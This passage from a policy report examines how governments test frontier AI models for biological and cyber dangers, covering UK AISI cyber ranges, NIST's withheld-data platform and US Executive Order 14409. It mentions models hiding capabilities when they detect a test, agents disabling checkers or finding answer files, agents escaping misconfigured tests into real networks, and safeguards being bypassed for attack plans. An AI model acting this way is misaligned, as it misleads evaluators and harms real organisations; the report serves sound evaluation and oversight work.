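A test can also fail by understating what the model can do. A badly worded prompt, too little time to reason or a faulty connection to the developer's servers can all lower the score. Testers therefore try different prompts and settings, a process called elicitation. But they may keep adjusting until the model does well on those particular questions, and then mistake the result for general ability.

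The International Network recommends dividing a test's questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for free exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score only. This is hard with a small test. The Virology Capabilities Test has only 107 questions that don't require an image, so between 21 and 32 would remain for the final score. If a model got half of those right, the margin of error would be roughly 20 percentage points either way. The network accepts that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more.

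Testers also need a rule for scoring refusals. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and correctly answers 45 of the other 60. Its score is 45 per cent if refusals count as failures and 75 per cent if testers leave them out. *ABC-Bench* leaves them out, while Zhang and colleagues scored models' refusals as zero on one of their tasks. Leaving refusals out measures ability better if the refused questions are no harder than the rest. Testers can avoid this assumption by using a version of the model without safeguards.

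Some models also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. They might refuse more, try harder or hide what they can do. Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks like "this looks like an evaluation", but the network warns that a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Nobody has a reliable way to measure whether a model has recognised a test. Testers can make prompts look more like ordinary use, and they can compare performance on the dangerous task with performance on a harmless task that needs the same skill. If a model troubleshoots a harmless virus well but a dangerous one badly, the difference is worth investigating.

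### Leaked questions and NIST's withheld data

A model may also score well because its training text included the questions and answers. In the computer study, a few human participants also came across questions from two public tests online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data for one of those tests early.

In July 2026 NIST launched a platform meant to prevent this. Under NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), an organisation can submit a private dataset and a task, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the models on the data in its own closed environment and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The data provider learns how good the models are at its task, and developers get a fair comparison without seeing the questions.

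The platform doesn't yet test for dangerous capabilities. It opened with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page describes the initial tasks as image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tasks and to accept sensitive but unclassified government data. The platform could then suit some biological questions, but not those based on classified intelligence. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

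Withholding data doesn't stop every form of cheating. An AI agent may find a solution file that the testers left on the computer, search for the answer online or disable the program that checks its work. The network advises testers to cut off internet access where the task doesn't need it, isolate the test computer and read the records of what the model did. Reading these records is slow, so other models can search them for suspicious behaviour, as long as people check a sample of the findings.

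### Too few experts to set the standard

Testers need experts to write questions, attempt them and mark open-ended answers. Anyone who wrote or reviewed a question can't also provide the human baseline for it, which makes it hard to find enough people in a field with only a few dozen suitable experts. The baseline also depends on the test conditions. Virologists had 15 to 30 minutes for each question in the Virology Capabilities Test, and more time might have raised their scores, and with them the threshold for "as good as an expert".

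Marking can use up even more expert time. Gupta and colleagues needed at least four expert assessments for each of about 700 plans, or around 2,800. Language models can do some marking more cheaply, but testers first have to compare their marks with human marks. The network also warns that automated marking leads testers to measure what a machine can score, even if it isn't what they most want to know.

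Institutes could partly ease the shortage of experts by saving the scarcest ones for the hardest judgements. Two experts could mark every plan in a sample, with a third joining only when they disagree, while an automated marker handles simple factual questions. If institutes in different countries share a baseline, they must all collect it under the same conditions, or the pooled figure will mix fast answers with slow ones.

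### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Secret questions are harder to leak or misuse, but outside experts can't check them for mistakes. If the answer key for a secret pathogen test is wrong, a capable model loses marks for correct answers, and officials may conclude that it is safer than it is.

Governments sometimes withhold more than the test questions. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The administration later declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing framework, even though it had reached an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).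 Officials can have good reasons to delay publishing a result, such as a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet. But a general description of how they run a test rarely helps anyone cheat on it, so the risk of leakage does little to justify withholding that description.

A government could keep the questions secret but publish their number, the skills they cover, the human baseline, the rule for refusals and the margin of error. It could also register its method and threshold before receiving the model, as Hong and colleagues registered their trial in advance. Outsiders could then at least see whether officials changed the standard after learning the score.

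Outside specialists with clearance could check the rest by sampling. If 30 answers in a 300-question test are wrong, a reviewer who carefully checks 30 questions at random has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one error, which would justify a full review. Sampling can't reveal missing subjects, because it only covers questions already in the test. To find those, the reviewer needs to see the threat model, or a second team has to design its own test without seeing the first.

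### Replacing a saturated test without losing the trend

METR notes that models seem to beat most biology benchmarks within months. This short useful life makes a benchmark more expensive than its price suggests. METR puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at an estimated $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, at $2.9 million, compared with $1.9 million for the laboratory trial.

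A test stays useful longer if it includes tasks no current model can finish and gives credit for partial progress, like the 22 steps in the laboratory trial. Even so, testers should start on a replacement while the best models still fail a good share of the questions.

When testers replace a test with a harder one, they should run the earlier models on the new test too. Suppose three models score 70, 85 and 96 per cent on the old test, and the next model scores 60 per cent on the new one. From those scores alone, the next model looks worse. But if the first three models score 20, 35 and 50 per cent on the new test, the next model did better than all of them. Testers have to make this comparison while they still have access to the older models. They should also keep full records and label each version of the test, so that nobody later mistakes a change in the questions for a change in the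 models.

Keeping some old questions in the new test also helps show whether a model has already seen them. If a new model gets 90 per cent of the old questions right but only 50 per cent of new ones that people find equally hard, it has probably seen the old ones. Statistical methods can help link results from the old and new tests. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) explains that NIST separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its estimated accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. When the questions change, the second figure is the one to track, but it is reliable only if the old and new questions belong to the same range.

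A new test may need a different threshold. If experts score 22 per cent on the old test and 40 per cent on the new one, a threshold set at expert level has to rise from 22 to 40 per cent. Officials should set the new threshold before they see any new model's score.

Uplift studies also need recalibration because the comparison group is supposed to use the tools people already have, and those now include AI. Zhang and colleagues had to steer their comparison group away from the AI summaries in Google's search results, and Hong and colleagues blocked AI models on the laboratory's network. Comparing people who use a new model with people who use the internet without AI measures the total effect of AI. To decide whether to release the new model, officials also need a group that uses the models already available.

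The METR author proposes running a laboratory trial about every six months and using the results to check what the cheaper tests mean. At $1.9 million each, two trials a year would take more than a third of the $10 million that Congress gives CAISI, but less than 5 per cent of UK AISI's budget. Several models can share one trial, but if a single group uses them all, researchers can't tell which one helped. The proposal also assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards if a trial finds a problem after release, which rules out open-weight models.

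A saturated test can still help screen weaker models, including open-weight ones that lag behind the leaders. Once testers no longer need it for that, they can publish any questions that would not help an attacker. Outside experts can then check them for mistakes, which they could not do while the test was secret, and testers can correct the old scores before comparing them with new ones.

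## Cyber testing from 2023 to 2026 and whether it brought earlier action

Offensive cyber is the first domain where anyone can compare early tests with what came later. UK AISI started testing models' hacking skills in 2023. Those skills improved suddenly in 2026, and the British and American governments both had to respond. The records show fairly well when officials could have known about the danger, but much less clearly whether the tests made anyone act sooner.

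### From school puzzles to a company network

UK AISI's testers first questioned models in a chat window, then moved on to capture-the-flag challenges. In May 2024, AISI (2024) reported results for five unnamed, publicly available models. The testers used 83 challenges meant for high-school students and 12 for university students. A model passed a challenge if any of its three attempts succeeded.

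The best models solved more than half of the school challenges. On the university ones, they could sometimes work out what an unfamiliar program file did, but they made no progress on the other types of problem. Both sets of challenges were public, so the models might have learned the answers in training. To check this, the institute added ten private challenges, and the models did about as well on those. Leaked answers therefore probably don't explain the scores, though ten challenges allow only a rough check.

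The institute said its work did not show any model to be "safe" or "unsafe". It planned longer tasks in realistic settings, and its May 2025 research agenda included plans for cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from scouting to full takeover. The institute estimates a person would need 20 hours to finish it.

| Results published | Test | Best results |
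|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | School and university challenges | Over half of the school challenges solved, but few of the university ones |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower, a second range | The newer version finished in 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy, a hardened range | GPT-6.2 Astra finished in 12 of 12 and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11 completed runs |

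Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025.

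With only ten attempts each, chance could easily produce the rise from three successes to six. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control equipment, is more informative. The April version had got stuck in the ordinary office network before it reached that equipment, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack a factory or power plant. AISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

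Both ranges were easy targets. The model began with access to the network, no defenders were watching, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, and set out to build ranges with better defences.

### What Zero Energy added

In the earlier ranges, the designers deliberately left a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with no such planned route. The institute built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The models started with a computer connected to the network but no login details. Their only instruction was to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research department's systems.

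The models had to do original security research to succeed. *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

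The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. It had also switched off one of Windows' stronger protections, which did not work well in the simulation. The network had automatic defences but no security staff, and unlike most companies it used no cloud services. A mistake in the router settings also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports.

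Early tests gave officials a reliable account of what models could already do but a poor idea of how long they had left to prepare, because the institute was better at measuring models than at predicting their progress. Its mistaken forecast for Zero Energy was part of a pattern. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that progress in 2026 outran the institute's forecasts even though the institute kept raising them during the year.

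### Washington's response to Mythos

The United States also had a testing body, CAISI, before Mythos. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

These evaluations seem to have had little influence on the administration's decisions. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that this was partly because of the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted its web page about the new agreements without explanation. The administration later imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's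 GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI had only a minor role in these decisions.

The centre's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the Anthropic model's technical capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles. Most of this comes from unnamed sources, and advisers who argue in private may use test results without saying so.

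The government was also slow to get the model to its own defenders. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 17 June that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, had received full access about a week earlier. The access came roughly nine weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and the White House still hadn't set clear rules for how the agency should use the model.

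### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview. One part of it deals with defence. It gave agencies 30 days to strengthen government networks and set up a clearinghouse, where officials and companies would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The other part set up the testing of models, with a deadline of 60 days. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the following process:

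1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold. They consult other officials, including the head of NIST, CAISI's parent body.
2. The NSA's director decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA, the national cyber director and the president's science adviser.
3. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
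4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as banks and utilities can use the model to improve their security before the public gets it.

The text doesn't make clear whether the NSA's director is responsible for the first step, the second, or both. It describes the threshold and the designation of models, then assigns "such a determination" to the director.

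If a developer submits a model on 1 September and the NSA decides that it is covered, the government has until the end of the month to study it. That may be tight, because a dozen attempts like GPT-6 Astra's on Zero Energy would take about three weeks at the median time if testers ran them one after another, although they could run several at once. If testers found a serious danger on day 20, they could ask the developer to wait, but the order would not let them block the release. The order also states that nothing in its testing section authorises a compulsory licence or approval.

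A developer can also decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that refusals, narrow criteria or too short a review could leave gaps in coverage. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets, and that holding detailed information about models and cyber threats would make the government's systems a more attractive target.

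Developers may still feel some pressure to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company might join the voluntary scheme to avoid a similar suspension, or stay out for fear that a bad test result would lead to one.

The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model could give excellent advice on making a pathogen and still not count as a covered frontier model if it were poor at hacking. CAISI can test for biological and chemical dangers under its own agreements, but the order doesn't require those tests or assign anyone to act on the results.

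### From the August deadline to December

Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported on 4 August that a White House official said the framework had met its deadline. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the threshold is, whether any model has crossed it, or whether the agencies finished a working benchmark or only a plan for one.

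In October NIST, the NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance on accidents during AI training and testing. Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and asked his science and technology council for a report on risks. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice thinks these appointments treat model safety as a matter of national security and secrecy, at the expense of privacy and civil rights (quoted in Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026).

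On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office issued a statement after AI companies told them of discoveries that weakened some of the encryption now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* attributes the disclosures to the developers and mentions no government test, so officials may still depend heavily on companies to tell them about new capabilities.

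### One agency as rule-maker and judge

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects to how much of the process depends on the NSA's director, who in its reading both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Its paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside can catch technical mistakes. For example, if the benchmark missed a common way of breaking into cloud accounts, a model that was very good at it could fall below the threshold, and the agency would have no independent reviewer to point this out.

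The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure premises and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for income. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because the order contains none.

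The research centres would be less independent of the NSA than of developers, because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which sponsors several of them. They could find a faulty test but might hesitate to embarrass an important client. The federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money. The delay would be shorter if the centres reviewed the benchmark before any model arrived, instead of using part of each 30-day window.

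There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Models can learn the questions in any widely distributed test, as Scale AI's Max Fenkell told FedScoop. A cyber benchmark might also contain software flaws that nobody has fixed, or reveal how the NSA breaks into networks. A developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it.

These arguments don't apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners. A hospital could learn what security it needs to qualify without learning anything about the test. Keeping the rules secret also makes favouritism harder to detect, and early access to a powerful model may be valuable to a company for reasons unrelated to security. The case for publishing the rules, as the federation asks, is therefore stronger than any case for publishing the benchmark, which the federation does not request.

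### Warning, influence and action

A test gives warning if officials learn about a capability before it causes serious harm. It has influence if the result changes a decision, and it leads to action if someone then reduces the danger. The early cyber tests did best at giving warning.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the model's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their point that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that UK AISI could check Anthropic's claims independently because it had been running the same tests since 2023. AISI's results partly support the sceptics, since GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones, one of its tests, as often as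 the first version of Mythos Preview. But no earlier model had finished it at all, so the capability was new, though not unique to Anthropic's model.

AISI had also given some warning before Mythos. Its *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* refers to earlier AISI research on agents' rapid progress in realistic attacks, and introduces joint work with the NCSC on how defenders could use AI to find weaknesses and respond to intrusions. That work was already public when AISI reported on Mythos Preview.

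In Britain, the path from a test result to official advice is easy to follow because UK AISI works with the NCSC, which advises businesses. In May 2026 the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a wave of urgent software updates as AI made flaws easier to find, according to the OECD's *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026). In December the NCSC published its advice alongside the Zero Energy result. Transformer reports that UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

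CAISI had less influence, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments. Ministers can still act on a secret report, but hospitals can't learn from it that they should update their computers, and Congress can't ask why nobody acted on its findings. By contrast, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, publicly reported that November that its investigators could get detailed plans for attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite their safeguards (Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). The GAO does not answer to the White House, and that independence may matter more for publication than the sensitivity of the subject.

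There is less evidence of action in Britain. In December the NCSC advised organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, cut unnecessary internet connections, and take old systems offline if nobody could update or monitor them. Haigh acknowledged that none of this was new. Nobody has published figures showing how many organisations followed the advice, and organisations may have little time to act. The institute thinks open-weight models could have similar hacking skills in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*, and an attacker could run those models without a developer's safeguards.

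The United States took stronger action than Britain, although its testing body had less influence. It restricted models, ordered agencies to improve their defences and, by its own account, completed a testing framework 116 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. This is probably partly because the leading developers are American, so the US government can put pressure on them in ways that the British government cannot. A good testing institute cannot make up for a lack of that power, and a government that has it may use it without listening to its testers.

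### Do tests reassure without constraining anyone?

Some AI safety campaigners think this gap between testing and action is a flaw in the whole approach. They argue that tests matter only if someone has to act on a bad result, and that governments have mostly not required this. They also object that outsiders have to prove a model is dangerous, when the developer should have to prove it is safe. Testers depend on developers for access, so they have a reason not to criticise them. Politicians may then take the testers' silence as a sign that there is no problem, and put off passing laws.

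The American order fits this description in several ways. Developers choose whether to take part, the government gains no power to stop a release, and the public doesn't learn the result. The British tests of 2024 could also have encouraged complacency. A minister who read that models struggled with university-level challenges might reasonably have put cyber aside for a few years, even though the institute warned that it was not declaring any model safe.

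The criticism applies less well to the British results of 2026, because UK AISI published alarming findings about Anthropic and OpenAI models while it still relied on both companies' goodwill. The campaigners' claim that governments never restrict models is also out of date, since the administration blocked two Anthropic models. But if Transformer's account is right, the tests had little to do with that decision, so it adds little to the case for testing.

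Defenders of evaluations reply that lawmakers can't require a test that nobody knows how to run. Once testers have working methods and trained staff, a law can make their work compulsory. The EU's AI Act supports this reply, because the Commission's power to evaluate models would be of little use without tests and people to run them. Even if developers had to prove that their models were safe, they would need tests to do so, and the government would need people able to judge the evidence.

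The reply justifies paying for tests before a law requires action. It doesn't show that testing makes such a law more likely, and the United States chose a voluntary scheme after more than 40 evaluations. The campaigners' strongest point is that if a government has no plan for what to do when a model reaches the threshold, politicians may take a reassuring result as a reason to delay and may still do nothing after a worrying one.

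### When a test reaches a real network

Cyber tests also caused harm in 2026. Misconfigured tests that should have kept AI agents inside a simulation let them reach real organisations' systems. When the White House completed its framework in August, Stanciuc noted that rogue agents had broken into real companies only weeks before. In September, CBS News reported on another hacking incident, disclosed by Anthropic, and described it as the fourth of its kind.

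Careful testers make similar mistakes. The router error in Zero Energy gave the models access that UK AISI had not intended. It did no harm outside the simulation because the institute had turned the internet off, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. CursDeGuvernare adds that the institute separately monitored what the models did. With a live internet connection, the same error could have had much more serious consequences.

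The American guidance from October lists ten voluntary practices for such accidents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they include that testers should watch for unexpected activity, shut down unwanted behaviour, confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume, and notify the government. CAISI helped write the guidance and drew on its own experience of running tests securely, so its evaluations have been useful for more than judging models.

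For these reasons, testing costs more than just running the model. At the median cost, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy come to about $2,000. But if each run had a one in 10,000 chance of reaching a real network and doing $5 million of damage, the expected damage would be $500 a run, about three times the cost of the run. A single wrong setting could also expose every run in the series, so testers can't treat each one as a separate small risk.

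Isolating a test from the internet may make it understate the danger, because the model can't look up a newly published flaw or download a tool as a real attacker would. Testers can copy some of that material into the simulation, but they then have to keep it up to date. They also have to strengthen their own defences as models improve, because a model that can break into a hardened company network may be able to escape a badly built test. The risk of escape is much smaller for most written tests in biology.

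### The missing comparison

Nobody can know whether governments would have acted later than they did in 2026 if the early tests had not been run. They also had other warnings. Anthropic publicised the danger of Mythos Preview. Years earlier, the NCSC had judged from intelligence assessments that attackers of every kind were already using AI to some extent. In a later assessment, it saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences did not improve. Officials might have reached much the same conclusions from these warnings alone.

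Comparing Britain and the United States does not show whether testing brought earlier action either. The two countries differ in their power over developers, their politics and the size of their testing bodies. Both were also testing models before Mythos, so neither shows what a government without tests would have done. No one can tell whether the steps they took have prevented attacks, because the number of attacks also depends on what criminals and hostile states choose to do.

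The clearest link between a test and a response is the NCSC's advice of December 2026, which came out on the same day as the Zero Energy result and referred to it directly. The measures were familiar, but Haigh described their urgency as new, so the test may have changed the timing and force of the advice more than its content. The link is much harder to trace for the American order, because the order cites no test result and the administration has not published the framework that followed it or CAISI's assessments since June.
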